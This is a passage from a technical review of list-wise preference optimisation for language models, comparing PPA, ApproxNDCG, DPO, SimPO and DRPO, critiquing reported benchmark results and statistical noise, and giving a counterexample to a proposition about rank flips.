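position(j) = 1 + Σ σ(α(sᵢ − sⱼ)), summed over the other responses i

With α = 1, the scores 9, 5, 2 and 1 get positions of 1.02, 2.05, 3.22 and 3.71. A larger α makes the sigmoid steeper and brings the positions closer to whole numbers. (Zhao and colleagues write that the approximation gets worse as α rises, but their formula implies the opposite.)

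Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski object that ApproxNDCG needs a second approximation to count only the top k positions, and that a sigmoid's gradient can vanish. Their own loss did better than ApproxNDCG in their web-search tests. The vanishing gradient is a concern at α = 25, the value Zhao and colleagues chose for language models. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid's slope is about 67,000 times smaller for a pair whose log-likelihood ratios to the reference model differ by 5 nats than for a tied pair.

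### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called ListUltraFeedback, with about 60,000 training prompts. For each prompt they combined four responses from the UltraFeedback dataset with five from a Llama 3 8B model and labelled all nine with ArmoRM, an open reward model. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the other five, so each list has eight responses.

The models trained were Qwen2-0.5B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines all used the same implicit reward and included DPO on only the best and worst responses, DPO on all 28 pairs, LiPO-λ and the Plackett-Luce loss. SLiC, another pairwise baseline, uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1.

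The main measure is the win rate against the model before preference training. Two reward models judged answers to 1,968 test prompts. One was ArmoRM, and the other was a pair-preference model, which reads both answers and picks a winner. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to AlpacaEval and to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, another chat benchmark. The table gives results for Qwen2-0.5B, in per cent.

| Method | Pair-preference model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average |
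|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 60.75 | 56.86 | 57.95 | 52.81 | 57.09 |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.82 | 60.54 | 57.23 | 53.13 | 58.68 |
| SLiC | 63.31 | 60.70 | 61.00 | 53.75 | 59.69 |
| LiPO-λ | 62.30 | 59.04 | 58.72 | 55.31 | 58.84 |
| Plackett-Luce | 63.03 | 59.76 | 57.05 | 53.13 | 58.24 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.46 | 58.59 | 58.16 | 55.94 | 58.54 |
| PPA | 64.25 | 61.36 | 61.64 | 53.44 | 60.17 |

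PPA leads on three of the four measures, but ApproxNDCG, LiPO-λ and SLiC all beat it on the fourth, MT-Bench. Its average is half a point above that of SLiC, a pairwise method with no list metric. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 59.33 for ApproxNDCG, which would put it third, but its four scores average 58.54, below LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO. Their claim that both NDCG methods beat the baselines therefore holds only for PPA.

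Results on the larger models are mixed. On Mistral-7B, PPA averages 80.85, compared with 80.71 for LiPO-λ and 78.25 for all-pairs DPO, but it leads only on AlpacaEval. RankNet, an additional baseline, beats PPA on both reward-model measures for Mistral-7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPA beats the next-best method by 0.5 to 1.4 points with both reward models and on AlpacaEval, but all-pairs DPO has the higher win rate on Arena-Hard, 61.6 to 60.2.

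PPA and all-pairs DPO took about the same time to train on Mistral-7B, so speed is not a reason to prefer either. PPA took 11 hours 39 minutes and all-pairs DPO took 12 hours 38 minutes, a difference that Zhao and colleagues put down to random variation. PPA's sorting takes about 50 times as long as DPO's pairwise calculation, but only 37 milliseconds per list. Running the model on eight responses instead of two adds far more time, since DPO on a single pair took under three and a half hours.

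### List size, gain and discount

The ablations, all on Qwen2-0.5B, show how much each part of PPA contributes. The table gives win rates by list size at β = 0.1, judged first with the pair-preference model and then with ArmoRM.

| Responses per prompt | DPO, all pairs | SLiC | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8 / 56.9 | 63.4 / 59.1 | 61.9 / 58.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 / 60.9 | 63.8 / 61.4 | 62.9 / 60.0 |
| 6 | 63.0 / 59.5 | 63.6 / 61.2 | 64.0 / 60.1 |
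| 8 | 63.8 / 60.5 | 62.7 / 60.3 | 64.3 / 61.4 |

PPA improves steadily as lists grow, which supports the idea that it uses the extra responses. Zhao and colleagues say it consistently beats the other methods with more than four responses. With six responses, however, SLiC does better under ArmoRM, and at β = 0.05 four of the baselines beat PPA under the pair-preference model. SLiC with four responses also does about as well as PPA with eight.

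With two responses, the PPA and DPO objectives differ only in the logarithm and the label weight, but PPA still beats DPO by 1.2 points with the pair-preference model and 1.1 with ArmoRM. With eight responses, its lead is 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. Ranking a whole list is therefore not needed to explain PPA's advantage over DPO on this model.

Using the label itself as the gain lowered the win rate slightly at β = 0.1 (63.5 and 61.3 per cent with the two judges) and had a mixed effect at β = 0.05. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the gain function needs to reflect the right order and the relative quality of the responses, but that its exact form matters little. This is a weak test, because the usual gain is nearly linear here, as it is with LiPO's labels. The choice of gain would matter more with whole-number grades.

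Counting only the top four positions of a list of eight lowered the win rates to 61.9 and 59.4 per cent, a little below the results with lists of four. The lower half of the list evidently helps even though NDCG gives it little weight. Steeper discounts, such as 1/position or 1/position², also did worse than the logarithmic discount.

One of the other discounts, one over the square root of the position, falls from 1 to 0.35 across eight places, and the logarithmic discount falls from 1 to 0.32 along a similar curve. The two losses are almost the same, yet their win rates differ by more than a point with both judges. That difference may be noise, and it is larger than PPA's lead over SLiC.

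### How much of the lead is noise

The RankNet results support the same conclusion. RankNet uses the same pairwise loss as DPO, so RankNet on implicit rewards should match all-pairs DPO, although Zhao and colleagues do not say exactly how they implemented it. On Mistral-7B, their RankNet run won 86.9 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons and their all-pairs DPO run won 82.8 per cent. If the objectives were identical, something other than the loss caused the four-point gap.

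The win rates have considerable sampling error, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on the 1,968 test prompts and 1.7 points on AlpacaEval. Comparing methods on the same prompts removes some of this error, but not the variation between training runs. The published settings for the larger models list a single random seed. Zhao and colleagues also chose PPA's temperature using the same kind of win rate that they report.

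ArmoRM both labelled the training data and served as a judge, so a method that fits its labels closely, mistakes included, will score highly with it. Without ArmoRM, PPA's lead over SLiC on Qwen2-0.5B shrinks only from 0.48 to 0.42 points, but its lead over LiPO-λ on Mistral-7B shrinks from 0.14 points to 0.01. The pair-preference model is not fully independent of ArmoRM, since the same developers released both reward models and built both on Llama 3 8B.

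Response length may explain part of the AlpacaEval results. GPT-4 judges often favour longer answers, and Zhao and colleagues do not report correcting for this. In their 2024 Mistral-7B results, the four methods with the longest answers also have the four highest AlpacaEval win rates.

| Method | Average length | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 877 | 74.8 |
| SLiC | 1,023 | 83.3 |
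| Plackett-Luce | 1,041 | 83.5 |
| DPO, all pairs | 1,054 | 82.8 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 1,096 | 86.7 |
| PPA | 1,120 | 87.5 |
| LiPO-λ | 1,140 | 86.1 |
| ApproxNDCG | 1,284 | 85.8 |

Within the top four, longer answers do not do better, so length cannot be the whole explanation. But it could account for much of the five-point gap between PPA and all-pairs DPO.

Twenty human raters each judged 15 pairs of answers, giving 300 judgements across three match-ups. They preferred PPA to the starting model 68 per cent of the time, to DPO 55 per cent and to LiPO 54 per cent. If the pairs were split evenly between match-ups, each figure comes from 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about ten points. The preference over the starting model is clear, but the results against DPO and LiPO are compatible with no difference, even when pooled. It would take about 385 comparisons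 per match-up to distinguish 55 per cent from 50 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues say these ratings confirm consistent improvements over all three opponents. The ratings agree in direction with the automatic judges, which put PPA ahead of DPO by 55 to 60 per cent. PPA is probably at least as good as DPO on this kind of data, and may be a few points better. The evidence that it beats the best pairwise baselines is weak.

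### A closer approximation gave worse models

Zhao and colleagues found that win rates tended to fall as they lowered the temperature and the smooth loss approached true NDCG. If NDCG were the right training objective, a closer approximation should produce a better model, as long as the optimiser still works well. ApproxNDCG likewise did best at an intermediate setting. Too much smoothing can also do harm, since the slope is close to zero at T = 10.

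The first of the paper's two explanations is that true NDCG is a step function, so a close approximation has flat stretches with no gradient and steep jumps between them. This makes gradient-based optimisation difficult, but NDCG could still be the right target for a method that doesn't use gradients.

The second is that many lists contain several good responses with nearly equal labels, and ranking these strictly can lower the likelihood of good answers. That would be a problem with the target itself, but such errors barely lower NDCG. In a list of two with labels of 0.90 and 0.89, the wrong order lowers it by only 0.003. The harm more likely comes from the shape of the approximation, which concentrates even a small change in NDCG into a steep jump. At a tie, the slope at T = 0.01 is 100 times the slope at T = 1, and all responses are tied when training starts.

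The choice of score suggests another explanation. NDCG on implicit rewards reaches 1 as soon as the order is right, however small the gaps. In the earlier example with five labels from 1.0 to 0.2, suppose training has put the implicit rewards in the right order, 0.1 apart. With β = 0.1, each response has gained one nat of log-probability on the next, or about 0.005 nats per token if the responses are 200 tokens long. The policy would hardly differ from the reference model, and its answers would probably be no better, but true NDCG would already be at its maximum.

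PPA's smooth loss at T = 1 gives this list a value of 0.89, up from 0.84 when all the scores were tied, so training continues to widen the gaps. At T = 0.01, training would almost stop widening them. For a list of two with the same gap of 0.1, the loss's slope at T = 0.01 is already about 55 times smaller than at T = 1.

This makes it harder to credit PPA's success to NDCG. At the temperature that works best, the loss rewards large margins, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, and differs from it mainly in weighting by labels and position and in limiting the influence of badly misordered responses. The experiments support that combination on lists of eight. Zhao and colleagues report win rates and successful rank flips but no NDCG on held-out lists, so their results do not show that a higher NDCG makes a better model. A lower temperature may have raised NDCG while lowering the win rate.

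## Rank flips in the PPA experiment, and whether the proof explains them

Besides win rates, Zhao and colleagues measured how often training corrects a wrong ranking. They report that PPA does so more often than DPO or LiPO, and in Proposition 5.2 they try to prove that an NDCG-based method should. Their proof contains an error, and DPO corrects far more pairs in some cases that meet all the proposition's assumptions.

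### Corrections and losses

A model can rank a pair correctly or incorrectly by likelihood, both before and after training. Suppose the reference model ranks 500 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and training corrects 100 of the incorrect rankings but makes 80 of the correct ones incorrect.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (500) | 420 | 80 (losses) |
| Wrong before (500) | 100 (corrections) | 400 |

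The policy now ranks 520 pairs correctly, so ranking accuracy has risen by only 2 points, from 50 to 52 per cent. The change always equals corrections minus losses, divided by the number of pairs. A successful rank flip is a correction, and here the policy flipped 20 per cent of the wrongly ranked pairs. Another method with 40 corrections and 5 losses would have fewer than half as many successful flips but would raise accuracy by 3.5 points.

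Chen and colleagues tracked all four outcomes in their DPO runs. A comparison of methods needs at least the corrections and the losses.

### What the flip experiment compared

The flip experiment and the proof are both later additions. In the 2024 version, Zhao and colleagues listed the lack of theoretical analysis among its limitations.

The results are in a chart with three panels. The first plots the share of successful flips during training for PPA, DPO and LiPO, with a dashed line where the losses of all three methods have converged. The second panel is a histogram of successful flips at that stage. PPA has more successful flips than DPO and LiPO in both. The third panel sorts flips by the likelihoods that the reference model gave the two responses.

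Zhao and colleagues give the values only in the chart, with no flip counts or percentages in the text or captions. They do not state which of the paper's three models the chart shows, at which step the losses converged, or whether the pairs came from the training or the test prompts.

It is also unclear which pairs were counted. The count could include all 28 pairs in a list of eight responses or only the best response against the worst. The paper also tests four versions of DPO that train on different pairs, but the chart labels its line only "DPO", without identifying the version. A version that trains on one pair per list would be at a disadvantage if the count covered all 28.

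The text and captions compare the methods only on successful flips, not on losses, where a correctly ranked pair becomes misranked. The conclusion that PPA "achieves higher ranking accuracy" therefore assumes that PPA's losses do not cancel out its extra corrections. That may well be true, but a method that moves likelihoods a lot in both directions would produce more corrections and more losses.

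Comparing the methods at the same step is also a problem, because a method that changes the policy faster will tend to have more flips at any given step. In Chen and colleagues' runs, DPO went on correcting rankings long after its validation loss reached its minimum, so the number of flips depends on how far training has gone. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference model would help to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of speed.

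The abstract makes the broader claim that NDCG-based approaches in general improve ranking accuracy more effectively than those based on the Bradley-Terry model. But the chart includes only one method that trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG. It omits ApproxNDCG, the paper's other such method, and counts LiPO as a Bradley-Terry method, although LiPO uses NDCG to weight its pairs.

The third panel, which is easier to interpret, shows that whether a pair flips depends strongly on the reference model's likelihoods. This fits the earlier finding that DPO must move a badly misranked pair much further than a slightly misranked one.

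### The argument of Proposition 5.2

The proof concerns pairs, not longer lists. The likelihood gap after training is the reference model's gap plus a shift, and the shift equals the margin between the two implicit rewards divided by β. Zhao and colleagues then make these assumptions:

1. The reference model's gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so half the pairs start in the wrong order.
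2. The shifts also follow a normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation t, and they are independent of the starting gaps.
3. Training with NDCG produces a smaller mean shift than DPO, and also a smaller spread.
4. The ratio m/t is larger for NDCG. This is equivalent to a higher chance that the shift is positive, because that chance is Φ(m/t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

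A pair whose starting gap is x, a negative number, flips when the shift is larger than −x. The probability of that is

Φ((x + m)/t)

The overall flip probability is the average of this expression over all misranked pairs. In the last step of the proof, Zhao and colleagues state that the expression is at least as large for NDCG as for DPO at every negative x, which would imply the same for the average.

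That last step is wrong. The quantity inside Φ is the sum of x/t and m/t. By the fourth assumption, m/t is larger for NDCG. But x is negative, so NDCG's smaller t makes x/t more negative, which lowers the sum. This effect grows with the size of the reference model's error.

For a large enough error, the first term outweighs the second unless the two spreads are equal, so the step is valid for all misranked pairs only if the spreads are equal. In that case, the third and fourth assumptions imply that the means are equal too, and the two methods would have the same flip probability.

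### A counterexample

Suppose the reference gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the NDCG shift has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the DPO shift has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. NDCG has the smaller mean, the smaller spread and the larger ratio of mean to standard deviation (2 against 1), so the example meets every assumption. The probability of a positive shift is 97.7 per cent for NDCG and 84.1 per cent for DPO.

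The table gives the probability that a pair flips for several starting gaps.

| Starting gap | NDCG shift | DPO shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 93% | 84% |
| −0.5 | 0.1% | 77% |
| −1 | less than 0.0001% | 69% |
| −2 | less than 0.0001% | 50% |

NDCG has the advantage only for pairs that start less than 0.105 below zero, about 8 per cent of the misranked pairs. For the rest, its shift is reliable but nearly always too small to change the order.

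Averaged over all misranked pairs, the flip probability is 0.158 for NDCG and 0.719 for DPO, the reverse of the order stated in the proposition. The expected outcomes for 1,000 pairs are as follows.

| | NDCG shift | DPO shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 500 | 455 |
| Losses | 0 | 45 |
| Corrections | 79 | 359 |
| Wrong before and after | 421 | 141 |
| Ranking accuracy after training | 57.9% | 81.4% |

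A separate calculation of the final accuracy agrees with the counts. The gap after training is the sum of two independent normal variables, so it has mean m and variance 1 + t². It is positive with probability Φ(0.2/√1.01), or 57.9 per cent, for NDCG and Φ(2/√5), or 81.4 per cent, for DPO.

The units do not matter, because all the probabilities would stay the same if the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 20 nats and every shift were 20 times as large. One case that satisfies the assumptions is enough to refute the proposition, so the example does not need to describe real DPO training, in which Chen and colleagues found far fewer corrections.

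### When the conclusion would hold

Other numbers that meet the assumptions do give the result Zhao and colleagues want. With the same reference gaps, if the NDCG shift has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the DPO shift has a mean and a standard deviation of 5, NDCG flips more than 99 per cent of the misranked pairs and DPO about 80 per cent. Most of these shifts are much larger than the reference model's errors, so nearly any positive shift corrects a pair, and the method that more often moves pairs in the right direction corrects more of them.

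When the shifts are small compared with the errors, their size matters more. The flip probability is then approximately

0.8 × (average shift, counting negative shifts as zero) / (standard deviation of the reference gaps)

For a normal distribution, the average in this formula rises with both the mean and the spread. Since the assumptions give DPO the larger mean and spread, they imply that DPO flips at least as many pairs as NDCG.

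The available evidence suggests that DPO usually produces small shifts. In the run that Chen and colleagues show in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the misranked pairs at its best checkpoint. By the formula, that would mean an average shift of at most about an eighth of the standard deviation of the reference gaps. That run used different data from the PPA experiments, and real gaps need not be normal, so this figure is only rough. But if PPA's training was similar, the proof's assumptions would imply the opposite of what the chart shows.

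### Does DPO accept a larger spread?

Zhao and colleagues base their assumptions about the shifts on how they describe what each method maximises. They write DPO's objective as the average margin and NDCG's as the share of pairs with a positive margin. They argue that DPO therefore allows a wide spread of margins, some of them negative, if the average is higher. They use the same descriptions to justify assuming that NDCG is more likely than DPO to produce a positive shift, but they don't derive this from either loss.

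DPO's loss flattens as a margin grows, so a very large margin on one pair cannot make up for an error on another. Minimising this loss is therefore different from maximising the average margin, as three invented sets of two margins show.

| Margins | Average margin | Mean DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 and −2 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 10 and −2 | 4 | 1.06 |

DPO's loss is much lower on the first set than on the third, even though the third has the highest average margin, so DPO does not simply maximise the average margin. The first two sets have the same average, but the one with the wider spread has more than three times the loss. This is because the logistic loss is convex, and it contradicts the assumption that spread does not affect DPO's loss.

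DPO's gradient weights are largest for negative margins, which also works against a wide spread. *FocalPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of DPO, likewise describes the DPO loss as emphasising pairs that the model struggles to rank, meaning those with wrong reward estimates.

The description of NDCG's objective does not quite match PPA either. With two responses, true NDCG depends only on whether the margin is positive, but PPA's smooth version keeps rewarding larger margins after the order is right. Zhao and colleagues got better models from this version than from close approximations of true NDCG. The assumption that PPA keeps margins small but positive therefore describes those approximations rather than PPA's own loss.

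PPA could still produce more positive margins than DPO. A bounded loss adds only a limited penalty for the few pairs that training is unlikely to correct, so training can concentrate on pairs that it can still improve. Measuring the margins would show whether it does, but the paper does not report the means and spreads of the shifts under the three methods.

### A perfect NDCG without a single flip

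A method could reach the maximum NDCG without flipping any pairs, because PPA calculates NDCG from implicit rewards, whereas a flip depends on likelihoods.

In this example, the reference model ranks three responses in exactly the wrong order. With β = 0.1, training has the following effect.

| Response | Reference log-likelihood | Policy log-likelihood | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −120 | −118 | 0.2 |
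| Middle | −110 | −109 | 0.1 |
| Worst | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The implicit rewards are in the right order, so NDCG is 1. But the policy still ranks the three responses in reverse, so none of the three pairs has flipped. Training on true NDCG would stop here because it cannot rise any further.

A perfect order of implicit rewards does guarantee that no pair goes from right to wrong, because that can happen only if the pair's gap shrinks, which means the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO, in which a pair that the reference model ranks correctly stays correct if its loss is 0.6 or less. The same argument works for any loss up to log 2 (about 0.69), which is the loss when the gap has not changed.

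If NDCG training did improve the order of the implicit rewards, the most direct benefit for ranking accuracy would therefore be fewer losses. In the counterexample, the NDCG shift causes almost no losses, compared with 45 per 1,000 pairs for DPO. The published comparison measures corrections, which a better order of implicit rewards does not guarantee.

### Other explanations for the result

One group has reported more successful flips for PPA than for DPO and LiPO. The error in the proof does not affect that observation, which is still subject to the uncertainties about the model, the pairs and the losses. But Proposition 5.2 does not explain the difference in flips. Zhao and colleagues call the proposition a "potential theoretical explanation" when they discuss the chart, though they state it as a proven result elsewhere.

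PPA may have moved the policy further from the reference model. Larger shifts produce more flips, but this would contradict the proof's assumption that NDCG training produces smaller shifts. On Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues report that PPA's answers moved further towards high reward-model scores than those of the other methods, which fits this idea. The evidence is weak, however, because the scores describe newly generated answers, while the flips concern responses already in the dataset. Differences in β could have a similar effect. The best value on Mistral-7B was 0.05 for most methods but 0.01 for the version of DPO trained on a single pair, and they do not report which values the flip comparison used.

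Another possible cause of the flips is the weight each pair receives. PPA's loss depends on labels and positions, while DPO weights all pairs equally at the start. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small synthetic example of how much such weights can matter. The example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy whose single parameter controls all three probabilities.

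| Comparisons of 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 1 | DPO's probabilities for responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

With unbalanced comparisons, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward is below the 1.0 expected from choosing at random. The best response becomes the most likely when the comparisons are balanced, although the other two are now in the wrong order. Both cases use the same loss and differ only in how many times each pair is compared.

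A large language model is far more flexible than this one-parameter policy, so the effect may be much weaker in practice. The chart is also weak evidence against this explanation, since LiPO had fewer successful flips than PPA even though it also weights pairs by labels and positions. A pairwise loss with PPA's own weights would be a better test.

A third explanation is that PPA's loss, unlike DPO's, gives little weight to pairs with strongly negative margins. If many of those pairs are hard to move, PPA could make more progress on the rest. There would then be more corrections among pairs with small reference errors, and perhaps more losses among the pairs that get little weight. Counting both outcomes by the size of the reference error would test this.

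Random variation could also account for some of the difference, since the text and captions do not mention repeated runs for the flip comparison.

As of January 2026, Zhao and colleagues had not posted a correction to the preprint since revising it in October 2025, and no one seems to have published a replication of the flip experiment or a reply to the proof. The team has released its dataset and models, so other researchers could count the corrections and losses for each method without repeating all the training.

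## SimPO and DRPO: scoring responses without the reference model

PPA replaces DPO's objective but keeps its score, the implicit reward. SimPO (Meng et al., 2024) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but scores each response by the policy's own likelihood. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), which changes both the objective and the score. Together with DPO, these methods cover all four combinations of objective and score.

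| | Score relative to the reference model | Score from the policy's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss on pairs | DPO | SimPO |
| Smooth NDCG on lists | PPA | DRPO |

LiPO-λ belongs in the left column of the table, between the two rows because it weights a pairwise loss by NDCG. *In-context Ranking Preference Optimization* (2025) groups PPA, under its earlier name, with DRPO because both train on a smooth version of NDCG. For ranking accuracy, however, the columns can matter more than the rows.

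Suppose a preferred response and a dispreferred one both have 200 tokens. The reference model gives them log-likelihoods of −220 and −200, and training changes these to −215 and −205. The table shows how each combination evaluates the pair after training, with β = 0.1 for DPO, typical SimPO settings (β = 2 and a target margin of 1), and labels of 1 and 0 for NDCG.

| | Implicit reward | Average log-likelihood per token |
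|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 0.31 (a tie would be 0.69) | 1.39 (a tie would be 1.31) |
| True NDCG | 1 | 0.63 |

Whichever objective is used, the pair is correctly ordered when scored by the implicit reward and wrongly ordered when scored by the policy's likelihood. A perfect order is equivalent to perfect ranking accuracy only when the score is based on likelihood.

### The SimPO loss

SimPO's score is β times the average log-likelihood per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss for a pair is

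L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

The target margin γ is a positive constant. The Bradley-Terry probability passes 50 per cent only when the preferred response's reward exceeds the other response's by more than γ. Meng and colleagues found that β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must be more than half a nat higher.

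When the two responses have equal average log-likelihoods, the SimPO loss is log(1 + e^γ), or 1.31 for γ = 1. Any lower loss means that the pair is in the right order by average likelihood, however the reference model ranked it. DPO's threshold depends on the reference model. With β = 0.1, a pair that the reference model misranks by 20 nats is in the right order only if its DPO loss is below 0.127.

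SimPO's gradient weight also falls less as training corrects the ranking. If both responses in that pair have 200 tokens, the error is 0.1 nats per token. Apart from constant factors, SimPO's weight for the pair starts at σ(1.2), or 0.77, and is still 0.73 when the responses become equally likely. That is 95 per cent of its initial value, compared with 24 per cent for DPO. Part of this difference comes from scale, since a β of 2 on the average is equivalent to a β of 0.01 on the total for a 200-token response.

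*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) points out that SimPO keeps increasing the preferred response's lead after it has become the more likely one, and argues that this makes a model overconfident whether or not the response is factually sound. The gradient weight is still half its maximum when the lead reaches γ/β and fades gradually beyond that, as in any logistic loss, so the paper is wrong to describe the increase as stopping there.

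### How often DPO's two orders differ

Meng and colleagues examined the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of these pairs, the dispreferred response had the higher average log-likelihood. SimPO removes this disagreement because its reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a constant. Its reward accuracy is therefore the same as its length-normalised ranking accuracy.

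SimPO can still rank a pair incorrectly by both reward and likelihood. But Meng and colleagues found that its reward agreed with the labels of held-out pairs more often than DPO's implicit reward did. Since DPO's likelihoods often disagree with its rewards, the two methods may differ more in ranking accuracy than in reward accuracy.

### What the average hides

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) states that SimPO's reward ranking matches the likelihood ranking at generation time. This is true if likelihood means the average log-probability per token, but it can be false for the probability of the whole response.

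A preferred response of 200 tokens might have a log-likelihood of −200, and a dispreferred one of 80 tokens a log-likelihood of −96. The per-token averages are −1.0 and −1.2, so SimPO ranks the long response higher. But the short response's total is 104 nats higher, which makes it about 10⁴⁵ times as probable. Even if training raised the long response's average to −0.7, giving it the target lead of half a nat per token, its total would be −140, still 44 nats behind. A researcher would therefore count this pair as an error when measuring ranking accuracy by raw likelihood, but as correct after dividing log-likelihood by length.

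Meng and colleagues justify using the average log-likelihood per token by arguing that it is roughly the measure that guides generation. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones, often uses this average. But chat models usually sample, so the probability of a response depends on its total log-likelihood. The average is therefore a convenient way to compare responses of different lengths, but it matches generation less closely than the argument implies.

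Training on the total is worse, however. To rank the long response first by total likelihood, the model would have to raise that response's average log-likelihood per token from −1.0 to above −0.48, assuming the short response's likelihood stayed the same. This would raise the typical token probability from 37 to about 62 per cent. Pairs with a longer preferred response therefore train the model to make long text very predictable. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. It also gave dispreferred responses a higher average likelihood than preferred ones when the preferred ones were shorter.

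The SimPO paper measured length bias as the rank correlation between average log-likelihood and response length on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the starting model's value. DPO falls in between because its score subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, which also tends to drop as a response gets longer. This subtraction partly corrects for length, so a method without a reference model needs another correction, such as length normalisation.

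### The score and the margin

SimPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four main setups. On Llama 3 8B, the rate was 22.0 per cent for SimPO and 18.2 for DPO with the base version, and 44.7 and 40.3 with the instruct version. The table gives the same measure for Mistral 7B, including tests that remove one part of SimPO at a time.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO, no length normalisation | SimPO, γ = 0 |
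|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 30.9 |

The last column comes closest to isolating the effect of the new score. On the instruct model, the new score accounts for 4.1 of SimPO's 5.3 points over DPO. On the base model, it accounts for only 1.7 of 6.4 points, and the target margin accounts for the rest. Without length normalisation, SimPO does worse than DPO on both models, so ranking by the policy's likelihood does not by itself improve on DPO.

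Two older methods in the same comparison, CPO and RRHF, support the same conclusion. CPO applies a Bradley-Terry loss to total log-likelihoods, while RRHF uses average log-likelihoods with a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the order is right. Both had lower length-corrected win rates than DPO in all four setups. They are imperfect tests of the score because they also add a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Still, RRHF's results suggest that a correct order with no margin is too weak a target.

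Too large a margin also makes the answers worse. As Meng and colleagues increased γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept rising, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also tended to lower the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. In terms of the two-by-two table, ranking accuracy improves while the answers eventually get worse, with the scoring formula unchanged.

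Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent. It also removed the term that discourages the policy from drifting. The drift still stayed reasonably small, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the model's robustness. They acknowledge that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

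### DRPO's sorting network

DRPO applies a smooth NDCG to length-normalised likelihoods. Where PPA sorts with NeuralSort, DRPO uses an odd-even sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. (Despite the name, it contains no trainable neural network.)

Sorting a list of K responses takes K layers. The first layer compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and swaps any two that are in the wrong order. The second does the same for positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Later layers alternate between these two patterns.

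A hard swap has no useful gradient, so DRPO swaps each pair partially. If the lower of two neighbouring positions has a score that is larger by d, the weight of the swap is

h(d) = 0.5 + αd, when αd is between −0.25 and 0.25

Outside that range, h(d) is 1 − 1/(16αd) for positive d and −1/(16αd) for negative d. With a larger steepness α, h(d) gets close to 0 or 1 at smaller values of |d|. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the network with the scores 10, 2, 4 and 8. The table shows these scores at each of the four layers, first with hard swaps and then with soft swaps at α = 1.

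| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Layer 1 (1–2, 3–4) | 10 / 9.94 | 2 / 2.06 | 8 / 7.94 | 4 / 4.06 |
| Layer 2 (2–3) | 10 / 9.94 | 8 / 7.88 | 2 / 2.13 | 4 / 4.06 |
| Layer 3 (1–2, 3–4) | 10 / 9.88 | 8 / 7.94 | 4 / 4.00 | 2 / 2.19 |
| Layer 4 (2–3) | 10 / 9.88 | 8 / 7.88 | 4 / 4.06 | 2 / 2.19 |

In layer 1, the scores 4 and 8 swap with a weight of 0.984, while 10 and 2, which are already in order, swap with a weight of 0.008. Average log-likelihoods usually differ by much less than these scores. With α = 1, two responses that are out of order by 0.2 nats per token have a swap weight of only 0.7.

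Each partial swap is a small matrix whose rows and columns sum to one, and multiplying such matrices preserves that property. The soft scores above therefore still add up to 24. NeuralSort needs Sinkhorn scaling to achieve this.

### From the soft order to diffNDCG

Multiplying the layers' matrices together gives the weight of each response at each position. DRPO then computes its loss, the negative of what Zhou and colleagues call diffNDCG, in three steps.

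1. Multiply the matrix by the labels, which gives a blended label for each position.
2. Turn each blended label into a gain with the usual formula.
3. Calculate NDCG from these gains.

PPA computes the gains first and then blends them. The order matters because the gain function curves upwards. If a position holds equal parts of two responses labelled 1 and 0, PPA gives it a gain of 0.5 and DRPO a gain of 0.41. With whole-number grades of 4 and 0, the gains would be 7.5 and 3. DRPO therefore penalises an undecided order more heavily than PPA does, but the difference is slight for labels between 0 and 1.

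### A margin that depends on rank

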